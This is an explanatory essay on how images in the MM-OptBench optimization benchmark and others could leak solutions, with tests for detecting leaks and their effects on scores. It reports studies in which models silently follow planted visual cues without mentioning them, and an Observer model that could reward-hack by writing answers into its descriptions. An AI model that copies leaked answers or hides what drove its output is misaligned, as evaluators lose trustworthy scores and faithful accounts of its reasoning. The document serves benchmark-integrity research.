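The fine-tuned Qwen model had the opposite problem. With the diagram, 56% of its answers reached the length limit, compared with 14% without it, and most of the answers that reached the limit were cut off. Among the answers that stayed within the limit, the diagram raised the share with a usable reconstruction of the network from 86.0% to 93.2% but lowered the share with a usable solution from 80.2% to 59.1%.

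Adding the diagram to shortest-path problems made little difference to Grok-4 and GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 64% to 36%. A picture can therefore hurt a weaker model even when the text contains everything it needs.

### Why oracle reading can't detect a leak

A much higher score under oracle reading, where the model gets the data as text instead of a picture, suggests that the picture was hard to read, as long as it contained the same data. But replacing the picture also removes any mark that gave away the solution, so this method can't show whether a leak raised the original score.

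Suppose a model reads half of a benchmark's 100 pictures correctly and solves 80% of the problems when given the right data. If it never reaches a right answer from wrong data, it would score 40% with the pictures and 80% with oracle reading. Suppose also that 20 of the pictures have the optimal value printed in a caption, which the model copies. It then gets those 20 right and 40% of the other 80, for a total of 52%, while the oracle score is still 80%.

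A researcher would see only the 52% and the 80%. A benchmark with no leaks would produce the same two scores if the model could read 65% of its pictures, because 80% of 65% is 52%. The leak therefore makes the pictures look more legible than they are.

Comparing models has the same limitation. On MM-OptBench's network problems, Gemini solved 68.7% with the pictures and GPT-5.4 solved 38.7%, but with the exact data they solved 86.7% and 88.0%. The natural explanation is that Gemini reads network diagrams better, though a faint mark on the best route that only Gemini noticed could have produced the same scores. Nothing in the paper suggests such a mark, but finding one would require examining the pictures or the program that drew them.

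## How leaks get through and how designers check for them

In MM-OptBench, the solution to a problem is already stored when the drawing program starts on the picture. The solution can leak into the picture if the program uses the wrong data and nobody notices.

### Eight steps from guideline to picture

Li and colleagues build every instance in eight steps. For the job-shop problem whose optimal value is 21, they would go roughly like this:

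1. Experts write guidelines for this type of problem, covering its size, the kind of picture and what would count as a leak.
2. The generator samples a structure, which here means the order in which each job visits the three machines.
3. The generator fills in the numbers, here the nine durations.
4. Experts, with help from a language model, check that the candidate makes sense. In a job-shop problem, for example, the jobs have to compete for machines.
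5. The reference solver finds the best schedule and certifies that it takes 21 units of time.
6. The generator writes the task text, the formulation, the solution file and the other records.
7. The drawing program produces the operation chart, which then goes through checks for legibility, correct labels and leaks.
8. A last round of checks decides whether to keep the candidate or reject it and generate another.

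Solving before drawing saves work, because a candidate that fails at step 5 never needs a picture. But it also makes nine start times available when the program draws the nine durations. As the main safeguard, the program draws from the reference solver's input parameters, which don't include the start times.

A designer could get a stronger guarantee by drawing the picture straight after step 3 and solving the problem later, because the drawing program would finish before there was a solution to copy. Some pictures would be wasted on candidates that the solver then rejects. The drawing program could also still solve the problem itself, or reveal an answer that the generator planted in step 2.

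Deriving every file from one record doesn't prevent leaks either. It keeps the files consistent with each other, but an image that reveals the solution can be consistent with them too. If the program drew a Gantt chart of the solved schedule by mistake, every duration and machine in it would still match the record.

Rejection works well for a fault in a single candidate, such as two cities too close together. It does little about a fault in the drawing program, because the replacement picture would have the same fault. When Li and colleagues find a recurring problem in their audits, they therefore change the generator's rules and regenerate the affected instances.

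### Why people do part of the checking

A program can easily check that every file exists and that no picture has changed, but a picture that leaks the solution can pass both checks. To detect changes, the program compares each picture's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one recorded earlier.

Li and colleagues use human inspection as well as automated screening to find leaks, because spotting one can depend on the layout and on what the drawing means. For example, a job's route through the machines is instance data that the picture has to show, while a vehicle's route through a city is the solution. A program that looked for routes would flag the first kind or miss the second, unless someone had told it which was which for every type of problem.

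The reviewers were a small group of authors and colleagues with experience in optimization. They would recognize a Gantt chart immediately but would be less likely to notice that some lines are one pixel thicker than others. The language model helps with checking at step 4, before there is any solution to leak.

Part of the expert review covers only a sample of the finished instances, so it is more likely to miss a leak that affects few of them. Suppose the reviewers looked at a random 78 of the 780 instances. If a faulty drawing program caused leaks in all 30 instances of one subcategory, the reviewers would have about a 4% chance of missing all of them. If a rare combination of settings caused leaks in only three instances, that chance would be about 73%. These figures assume that reviewers recognize any leak they see.

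Li and colleagues say that their checks reduce the risk of hidden solution leakage but don't prove that every picture is sound. They don't report how many candidates they rejected for leaking, so readers can't tell whether the checks caught many leaks or had few to catch.

### Where a solution could hide

The most obvious leak is a solution drawn visibly in the image. The table lists some less obvious ways that an image like MM-OptBench's could leak its solution. No one has documented any of these in MM-OptBench itself.

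| Place | What could go wrong | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Axis range | A designer hides the curve of stock levels, but the axis still runs to 140 although demand never passes 80 | Stock peaks at nearly 140 |
| Legend | The program adds an entry for each vehicle in use | How many vehicles the best plan needs |
| Caption | A title template includes the objective value | The optimal value |
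| Layout | The program places the nodes of a network closer together when the optimal flow between them is large | Which arrows carry the most |
| Drawing order | The program draws the roads on the best route last, so they lie on top wherever roads cross | Parts of the route |
| Second picture | Someone saves a solved chart, made for checking the solver, as `visual_1.png` | The whole schedule |
| Image metadata | The program stores a description with the cost inside the image file | The optimal value |

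A human reviewer would probably catch the second picture and might catch the legend. The drawing order is almost invisible unless the reviewer already suspects it. Neither a person looking at the picture nor a model that receives only the pixels can see the metadata. It matters if the model is an agent that can open the file, and a designer can remove it by saving a copy without it.

The model does receive file names and identifiers. The documented official prompt starts with a case ID and lists the names of the attached pictures. The standard picture names, such as `visual_0.png`, reveal nothing about the solution. A name like `route_412.png` would reveal the length of the best route, but there is no sign that MM-OptBench uses such names.

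The case IDs may contain a little more information. MM-OptBench's instances have names such as `pms_m_010`, for the tenth medium problem in parallel-machine scheduling. If the case IDs follow the same pattern, the model can read the problem's type and difficulty from them. The text usually makes the type clear anyway, but the difficulty could be a weak hint in graph colouring, where the levels differ partly in the number of colours needed.

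A case ID could matter much more to a later model trained on the published solutions, because the model could use the ID instead of the picture to identify which answer to recall. That would be contamination, not solution leakage, but designers can easily prevent it by giving each instance a new random ID for every test.

### A colouring planted in a matrix

Graph colouring gives the clearest example of a leak that every step after the second could preserve. The example has six points in three pairs, with a link between any two points from different pairs and no link within a pair. The optimal value is 3, because one colour per pair is enough, and any three points from different pairs are all linked to one another and so need three different colours.

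The generator starts with the pairs and uses them to decide where to put the links. If it also numbers the points pair by pair, it produces the matrix on the left, where an x marks a link. The matrix on the right shows the same problem with the point numbers shuffled.

```
Numbered by pair        Shuffled
    1 2 3 4 5 6             1 2 3 4 5 6
1   . . x x x x         1   . x x . x x
2   . . x x x x         2   x . x x x .
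3   x x . . x x         3   x x . x . x
4   x x . . x x         4   . x x . x x
5   x x x x . .         5   x x . x . x
6   x x x x . .         6   x . x x x .
```

The left image has three empty squares along its diagonal, one for each colour, so a reader who knows the convention only has to count them. In the right image, the pairs are 1 and 4, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5, and the squares are gone. It still has 12 links and an optimal value of 3.

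Shuffling the matrix doesn't make this small problem hard. Rows 1 and 4 are identical, as are the rows of the other two pairs, so a reader could find the pairs by matching rows. This isn't a leak, because the reader is working from the links themselves. Matching works here because the example includes every possible link between pairs. If a generator includes only a random selection of those links, two points of the same colour will usually have different rows, but the squares in a sorted matrix will still be empty. Sorting therefore gives away more in a realistic instance than it does here.

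A random shuffle of six points has a 1 in 15 chance of putting all three pairs side by side again, which would bring the squares back. The designer should accept that result, because reshuffling to avoid the squares would make the order depend on the planted colouring. A reader who knew about the reshuffling could then rule out one of the fifteen possible pairings.

Li and colleagues plant some of their colourings, with random links between the groups, but their description of the generator leaves it unclear whether the matrices come out sorted or shuffled. The published matrices would show which. Any sorted matrix would leak the exact answer, because the number of squares in it should equal the minimum number of colours, which is the value the benchmark scores. The pipeline rejects a graph if the solver's minimum doesn't match the intended one, which rules out cases where, for example, five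 groups are planted but four colours are enough.

A related pattern could come from cliques, which are groups of points all linked to one another. One medium configuration in the paper has 15 points and overlapping cliques, and an instance of that size has an optimal value of 5. If a generator gave the points of a five-point clique consecutive numbers, they would form a filled square on the diagonal, which would prove that the graph needs at least five colours.

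Designers outside MM-OptBench also plant solutions, sometimes to avoid having to solve the problem. *DIMACS13 Generative Benchmarks*, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes two generators for matching problems, in which the task is to pair items from two groups. The generators produce graphs with a known solution because finding the best matching exactly would be impractical at very large scale. If someone drew such a graph with the planted partners opposite each other, the solution would appear as a row of parallel lines. A benchmark made this way may have no solver's record to replace, so a leak test has to start with the planted answer.

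### What the filters give away

Even if no image in a benchmark reveals its solution, the choice of instances can still carry information about the answers. Li and colleagues describe several filters that depend on the optimal solution. They reject facility-location problems in which every site has to open or a single site would serve everybody at the lowest cost. In power generation, they reject cases where one generator is always enough or all of them must run in every period. They also require some project-scheduling problems to use a resource to its limit.

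These filters are useful because they remove trivial problems, and they leak little information. With four possible sites, there are 15 ways to open at least one. A reader who knows the filter can rule out opening all four and opening any one alone, which leaves 10. If all 15 were equally likely beforehand, knowing the filter would provide log₂(15/10), or about 0.6 bits, of information. The coverage circles in the picture would often rule out some of the same choices.

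Guessing from the filters can also go wrong. The scheduling filter requires that machine conflicts affect the schedule, but the optimal value can still equal the length of the longest job. In the example with three jobs, jobs 1 and 2 have to wait for machines, yet the optimal value is 21, the length of job 3.

Inspecting a picture can't reveal this kind of information, because it comes from the pictures that are missing from the benchmark. A designer can measure part of it by checking how well the best constant answer scores. If six of the ten medium colouring problems had an optimal value of 5, a program that always returned 5 would score 60% on them, and a model's score would mean little without that comparison.

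### Audits of other benchmarks

The most direct evidence on how often images contain their answers comes from medicine. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images, totaling 7,706 questions. The images came from sources such as journals and exam collections, where authors often add labels and arrows to help readers. An initial screen of 13,940 images found 5,645 cases of leftover text and 4,970 of hand-added marks or overlays.

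Most of that text is harmless, so Wang and colleagues screened it in two stages. GPT-5.4 first looked for images containing text and compared the text with the answer options. A second review then picked out 65 high-risk cases, less than 1% of the questions, where the text could reveal the answer or strongly narrow it down. Only 15 could be repaired directly, and 14 of those repairs passed a final check, which models carried out without human experts.

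Their rule is to repair an image if the repair keeps it medically valid, and otherwise to remove or redesign the question. When an arrow or circle pointed to the answer, they located the mark, edited that part of the image and put the edited part back. They then checked that the mark was gone and the medical content was undamaged. Human experts judged 45 of 46 sampled edits valid.

Some marks are part of the image itself. A metal plate in an X-ray can reveal that the patient has already had surgery, and painting it out would change the evidence. Wang and colleagues confirmed 9 of 1,347 candidate cases involving devices or surgical material as shortcut risks and classed 48 as borderline. The high ratio of borderline to confirmed cases suggests that even a careful definition leaves a lot to judgement. The same device can be the subject of one question and give away the answer to another. Similarly,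 a line between a worker and a job can show either a possible assignment or a chosen one.

The leak rate of less than 1% in the medical images can't be used to estimate MM-OptBench's. People made the medical images one at a time, so leaks are scattered among them. A program draws MM-OptBench's pictures, so one mistake could affect an entire subcategory of 30 pictures, or 3.8% of the benchmark. Such a mistake is easier to fix, because the designer can correct the program and redraw all 30 without editing any image.

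*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee et al., 2026) looked for a different and much more common fault in 19 benchmarks whose questions come with several images and are supposed to require more than one. Of the 32,688 questions audited, 21.2% could be answered from a single image and another 3.0% without any image. This is not solution leakage, because nobody had printed the answers on the images, but the method of finding these questions is relevant to leaks.

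The designers first removed 545 questions that four models all answered correctly from one image, under every rotation of the options (ABCD, BCDA and so on). Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then independently reviewed the rest. Each model answered every question once from the text alone and once with all the images, named any single image that was enough to answer it, and chose one of eight verdicts. A person settled the disagreements.

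To test the verdicts, Cho and colleagues turned some of the images grey and measured how much of the benefit of the images remained:

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

If a model scored 40% from the text alone, 64% with one image and 70% with all of them, one image would provide 24 of the 30 points gained, so ρ would be 0.8. Across 23 models, the median ρ was 0.78 on questions the audit had removed for not needing several images and 0.18 on questions it had kept, so the audit's verdicts matched how much the models' scores depended on having several images.

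Two human reviewers agreed on only 82.3% of a sample of 1,000 questions, and their answers matched the audit's verdict 82.6% of the time. They had to choose among eight verdicts, which is harder than saying whether a picture leaks, so reviewers of optimization pictures might be more consistent. Still, a benchmark that relies on expert review would be more convincing if two experts judged the same pictures separately and reported how often they agreed.

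### Tests for leaks

The non-interference test, which replaces the solver's record with a false one, would take little effort to run on MM-OptBench. The designer would have to replace the record between steps 5 and 6, before the generator writes any file that depends on the solution. For the job-shop problem, the designer could insert a schedule that ends at 30, redraw the chart with the same random seed and compare the two pictures pixel by pixel. Solving all 780 retained problems took about 0.6 hours of processor time, and the comparison needs neither a model nor a reviewer.

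This test would catch a line one pixel too thick, a changed drawing order or a shifted axis, all of which a person could easily miss. It would miss planted answers and answers that the drawing program computes. It would also miss any leak caused by the filters, because both pictures it compares show an instance that has already passed them.

To check for leaks in row order, a designer can compare each item's position with the solution. Suppose the best solution to a packing problem uses five of its ten items. If the order were random, those five would fill the top five rows in only one of 252 instances on average, so finding this pattern several times in a subcategory of 30 would be strong evidence of a leak. The designer can get further evidence by shuffling the labels and rows and running a model again, since a model that relied on the order would do worse.

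The comparison can flag a leak where there is none. In the power-generation table, for example, position would predict the solution because the cheapest generators are listed first and tend to run more. The designer would have to find out where the order came from. Both versions of this test would miss marks that move with the items, such as grey shading on the chosen rows.

Designers can also ask a model for the optimal value without letting it write code or work through the problem. A correct answer to a large instance would be suspicious, because few readers could solve one at a glance. Small instances are useless for this test because a model could quickly work out the answer, for example by adding up three rows to get 21 for the job-shop problem. Wrong answers don't show that an image is free of leaks, because the model may have missed the leak or not understood the convention behind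 it.

The greyed-out images in *ASTERISM* suggest a version of this test that also works on small problems. The designer removes the instance data from the picture but leaves everything else, including the title, axes, legend and case ID. For the job-shop problem, that means erasing the machine labels and durations. A model should then do no better than guessing. If it still returns 21, the number must have come from something left in the picture or from memory, and testing a new instance would show which. Unlike erasing a suspect mark, this test doesn't require the designer to suspect a particular mark beforehand. But it can't find a leak in the data's own arrangement, such as a sorted matrix, because erasing the data also removes the leak.

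A designer could also use a language model to judge whether a solution has leaked, as Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) do during training in *Seeing with You*. They train a single model in two roles, an Observer that describes an image in words and a Solver that answers a question using the description. The Observer earns a reward when the Solver succeeds, so it could earn that reward by writing the answer into the description. A separate language model, the judge, reads the question and the description to check for this. If the Solver gets six of eight attempts right, the Observer's reward is 0.75, but it drops to 0 if the judge finds a leak.

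That judge receives only text, without the image or the correct answer. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that this extra supervision may introduce noise. Judging optimization pictures would be harder, because the judge would need to recognize how decisions appear in each family of problems. Giving it the correct answer would help, but searching for that answer in the picture wouldn't be enough. In a colouring problem with an optimal value of 5, the number 5 also labels a row and a column. In a shipping network, the best flow on a busy arrow often equals its capacity, which the picture has to show. A sorted matrix can leak the solution without containing any suspicious number.

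A designer can measure how many leaks any group of reviewers misses by adding some on purpose. If a set of 100 pictures includes 20 with deliberate leaks and the reviewers find 17, they missed 15% of the leaks. The share of clean pictures they flag is the false alarm rate. This test covers only the kinds of leak the designer thought to add, so reviewers who found every shaded row might still miss a route whose roads lie on top of the others at crossings.

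## What a leaked answer does to a score

A leak that reviewers miss doesn't always change a score, because a model might overlook the mark or solve the problem without it. The argument that leakage makes a score invalid has four premises about each affected picture:

- The answer is visible.
- The model can read it.
- The model uses it in its response.
- The scoring accepts that response.

If all four are true, the model gets credit without doing the work. How much its score rises also depends on how often it would have been right anyway. Let q be the share of pictures that leak and a the model's accuracy on them without the leak. Let r, u and s be the chances that the model reads the answer, that it uses an answer it has read, and that the scoring accepts the result. The score then rises by roughly:

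q · r · u · s · (1 − a)

Suppose 20 of 100 pictures have the optimal value in a caption, and a model that would otherwise solve 40% of the problems always copies that value when it appears. The leak affects 20% of the pictures and changes the result on the 60% of those that the model would have missed, so its score rises by 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. A model that would have solved 95% of the problems gains only one point. Its score is nearly right, but nobody can tell from a correct answer whether it solved the problem.

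Li and colleagues don't report any test using pictures with deliberately leaked answers, so the evidence on whether models read and use a leaked answer comes from other kinds of visual questions.

### Reading and using a visible answer

Models can probably read an answer printed in an image at ordinary size. Shrinking MM-OptBench's images to 0.6 of their width and height barely lowered the scores of three weaker models, so those models should be able to read a caption in the same type size as the data.

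Fainter marks can also affect a model's answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. Each question had two versions, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer. The cue was a hint written on the image, a thicker box, or the object's position on the left or right. Some models relied on the thickness of the box. A slightly thicker road on a delivery map could influence a model in the same way.

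*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models follow such cues. One of its tasks asks for the colour of a particular polygon, such as the one with eight sides. Marks on the image suggest one of the answer options, but they don't change the polygon's colour, so a model can ignore them and answer by looking at the polygon. On 100 scenes, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 50 right without marks, 91 when the marks suggested the right option, and 4 when they suggested a wrong one. If the model still got the original 50 right when the marks were correct, the marks corrected its answers on 41 of the other 50.

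False marks give the clearest measure of how much a model uses the marks, because it has little other reason to pick the wrong option they indicate. For each model, the table covers only scenes that the model had answered correctly without marks. "Silent" means that the explanation didn't mention the marks.

| Model | Polygons: followed false marks | Silent | Recoloured photos: followed false marks | Silent |
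|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 40 | 19 of 68 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 2 | 0 of 45 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 4 | 12 of 41 | 12 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 7 | 8 of 26 | 7 |

The rate ranges from 17% to 94% on the polygons among models of similar size. It is much lower on the photos, so a model that follows marks in one task can ignore them in another.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also gave three commercial models a false mark and a false text hint together. On polygons, GPT-6 Luna followed them in 12 of 34 scenes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15 of 36 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20 of 42. On the photos, GPT-6 Luna followed them in none of 48 scenes and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. The text hint may have influenced the models too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the picture.

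The rates could be quite different in MM-OptBench. They could be lower because a model has to write an optimal value into a program to copy it, whereas it can follow a mark on a multiple-choice question by giving a letter. They could also be higher because a model may be more likely to rely on a hint when it can't solve the problem than when it only has to name a colour.

A designer could measure how often code copies an answer from the caption by printing false values. For the job-shop problem whose optimal value is 21, the caption could give 24. Code that returned 24 would very likely have copied it. If the caption gave the true value, code that returned 21 could have either copied or computed it.

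### What models admit

A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether it used a leak. In the polygon experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false marks in 44 scenes but mentioned them in only 4 of those. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a text hint for the same wrong option, the model followed the cues more often, in 49 of 50 scenes, and was also more likely to mention at least one of them. Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the hint, 8 mentioned the marks, and 6 mentioned neither.

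Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar difference between text and images. They used GPT-4.1 to sort models' explanations by whether they acknowledged reliance on the cue. Explanations from reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did so more often than those from other models, but still less often for image cues than for text cues. They almost never mentioned box thickness or an object's position.

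Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. Results on two sets of photographs fit this idea. In one, models had to tell water birds from land birds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 96% right when the background matched the bird and 64% when it didn't, and the rate at which it mentioned using the background was 76%. In the other, models had to say whether a celebrity had blond hair, which is more common among the women in the set. Accuracy was up to 10 points higher when the person fitted that pattern, but the rate of mentioning the use of gender was no more than 1% for any of the 12 models. By the same reasoning, a model might mention a caption that reads "best value 21" but not a thicker line.

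Explanations can also leave out ordinary visual evidence. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) removed one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs and tested eight open models on both versions (*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*). Some explanations didn't mention the object even when removing it greatly changed the model's answer probabilities.

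Asking a model to disclose the cues it used helps with detection but doesn't correct the score. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes with both false cues, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the cues in 39 scenes. MM-OptBench already asks models to list their assumptions, and a model might mention a leaked value there. Failing to mention one would be weak evidence that the model hadn't used it.

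### Pictures that show part of the solution

The effect of a partial leak depends on whether the model can work out the rest of the solution. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* with MIRA, a set of 546 visual problems that come with correct intermediate drawings. In one problem, the model must count the red points that lie where the outlines of two groups of points overlap. The drawing shows the outlines, but the model still has to find the overlap and count the points.

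The drawings raised the average score of 15 commercial models from 13.3% to 18.0%. Prompting the models to reason step by step in text left the average at 13.3%, so the gain came from the drawings. Scores on physics problems rose from 20.6% to 40.0%, but scores on puzzles rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on problems about cause and effect fell from 17.2% to 10.1%, even though it had correct drawings. Zhou and colleagues told the models to use the drawings, so a partial leak that nobody pointed out might help less.

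A complete answer can affect a score more than the reasoning behind it. In another experiment, Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed 50 photos with false cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and supplied the start of each reply, taken from the model's earlier response to the unmarked photo. The model got 38 right when given only the earlier answer, 30 when given the explanation with the answer, and 1 when given the explanation without the answer. The supplied openings differed in length and wording, so the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

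### Whether asking for code blocks the shortcut

MM-OptBench has some protection against copied answers because the model has to return a formulation and code. The official prompt asks for self-contained code that includes the instance data, and a model that follows this instruction will normally write a real program. A reviewer can also find a copied value in the code, whereas a copied letter on a multiple-choice test looks like any other answer.

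However, the official score doesn't depend on the formulation, and code that only returned 21 would meet the criterion as Li and colleagues word it. This is a weakness in the published rule, but such code might still fail because the evaluation program may contain checks that the paper doesn't describe.

A model could also use a leaked value less openly. Its program might build and solve the problem properly, but return the value from the caption if the solver failed. Or the model might use the caption to check its reading of the image. Suppose it can't tell whether the capacity from A to C in the four-link network from *GOBench* is 4 or 9. The largest flow is 7 with a capacity of 4, and 9 with a capacity of 9, so a caption that gives the correct answer, 7, shows that the capacity is 4. The code would contain the right data and no copied answer, but the model would have had help with the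 reading that the benchmark tests.

Leaked values become more useful when a model can revise its work. Li and colleagues gave three models one chance to correct each wrong answer after seeing what their code had returned, but not the reference answer. Qwen3-VL-Plus's score rose from 18.1% to 22.9%. If the pictures had shown the optimal values, the model could have compared its output with them and kept looking for a mistake if they differed.

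Repeated attempts also increase a leak's effect on the score. Suppose a model copies a visible value in a quarter of its attempts at problems it could never solve without the leak. Its pass@1 on those problems would be 25%, but its pass@4 would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%.

### Checking the decisions or changing the data

One fix is to make the code return its decisions so that the evaluation program can check them. For the job-shop problem, the code would return all nine start times, and the program would confirm that no machine does two jobs at once, that each job's operations are in order, and that the last operation ends at 21. A number copied from a caption would no longer be enough. MM-OptBench already checks the returned assignment in its satisfiability problems.

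This repair doesn't help if the picture leaks the decisions themselves. For example, start times copied from a Gantt chart form a valid schedule and would pass every check. The repair also requires a separate checking program and a fixed format for the decisions for each type of problem.

Another repair is to rerun the code on different data, which works against both copied values and copied decisions if the designer chooses the data well. The three-item cabin bag, where items B and C are the best combination under the 10-kilogram limit, shows why the choice of data matters.

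| What the program does | Original data (optimum 39) | All values doubled (optimum 78) | Limit raised to 11 kg (optimum 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 39 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Adds the values of B and C | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Solves the problem | Right | Right | Right |

Doubling the values changes the optimal value but not the best choice, so a program that hard-codes the leaked choice still passes. Raising the limit makes A and B together the best choice, so that program fails.

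MM-OptBench couldn't rerun a model's code with different data unless its prompt changed. Models currently write the instance data into the code, so the evaluation program has no standard way to replace it. The designer would have to ask for a function that takes the data as input, and specify the data's format. The model could then learn from the format what to look for in the picture, which would make the picture a little easier to read.

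Reruns also test only the modelling, so a model that misread the picture could still pass all of them by writing a general program. The benchmark would therefore have to score the original instance as well. Even then, neither repair would catch a model that had used a leaked value to check its reading, and only removing the value from the picture prevents that.

### Leaked solutions in SWE-bench

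The best-measured case of leaked solutions comes from a text benchmark, SWE-bench, in which each bug to be fixed comes with a written report called an issue. SWE-Agent with GPT-4, one of the leading systems in 2024, had officially solved 286 of the 2,294 issues. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) confirmed from the logs that 251 of its fixes had passed every test, and compared those with the developers' own fixes.

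Of the 251 fixes, 82 (32.67%) were for issues whose description or comments already contained the solution. Another 78 were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code, and had passed because the tests were weak. The rest were correct.

| Fixes counted | Number | Share of all 2,294 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Officially solved | 286 | 12.47% |
| Logs confirm that every test passed | 251 | 10.94% |
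| Without leaked solutions | 169 | 7.37% |
| Without weak-test passes either | 91 | 3.97% |

Leakage accounts for 82 of the 195 fixes removed, or 42%, so it explains only part of the fall from 12.47% to 3.97%. Aleithan and colleagues also give a corrected score of 5.49% in one place, which matches the score with the 35 fixes that weren't confirmed in the logs kept in.

Even the 82 fixes are an upper limit on what the leaks contributed. Aleithan and colleagues showed that the solution was in the text, but the model might not have used it, or might have fixed the bug without it. A comparison with the issues that the model failed to fix is missing. If a third of those had contained the solution too, having it in the text would have made little difference to success.

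SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and sound tests. Of the same system's 112 successful fixes there, 37 (33.04%) had the solution in the text. That is almost the same share as in the full benchmark, so the general quality review had not fixed the leaks.

By 2026, SWE-bench Verified had fallen out of favour for other reasons. In February of that year, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

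### Effects on rankings

Leaks can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because models differ in how well they read, how readily they follow a cue and how many problems they would fail without the leak. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's pictures leak the answer, and two models always use a leaked answer they can read. The stronger solver detects a faint mark 20% of the time and the better reader 90% of the time, but both can read an answer in a caption.

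| Model | No leak | Faint mark | Plain caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger solver | 55% | 56.8% | 64% |
| Better reader | 50% | 59% | 60% |

The faint mark puts the model that reads images better ahead. The caption helps both models and narrows the gap slightly, because the weaker solver has more failures to correct. Models that read images well therefore gain most from marks that other models miss, while an obvious leak tends to favour whichever model was failing more often.

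MIRA provides a real example of such a reshuffle. Without the drawings, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 16.9% and GPT-5 second with 16.5%. With them, GPT-5 moved into first with 25.9%, while Gemini improved only to 18.9% and dropped to fifth. GPT-5-mini climbed from seventh to third. Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same drawings, so the new order reflects how well each could use them.

A small leak could change which model ranks first on MM-OptBench. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by only 0.8 points, about as much as the same model's score varies between runs. Suppose the drawing program faintly marked the solution in the 30 pictures of one subcategory, and only Gemini used the marks. If they helped it solve 15 problems it had failed, its score would rise by 1.9 points and it would take the lead. The average for the six general-purpose models would rise by only 0.3 points.
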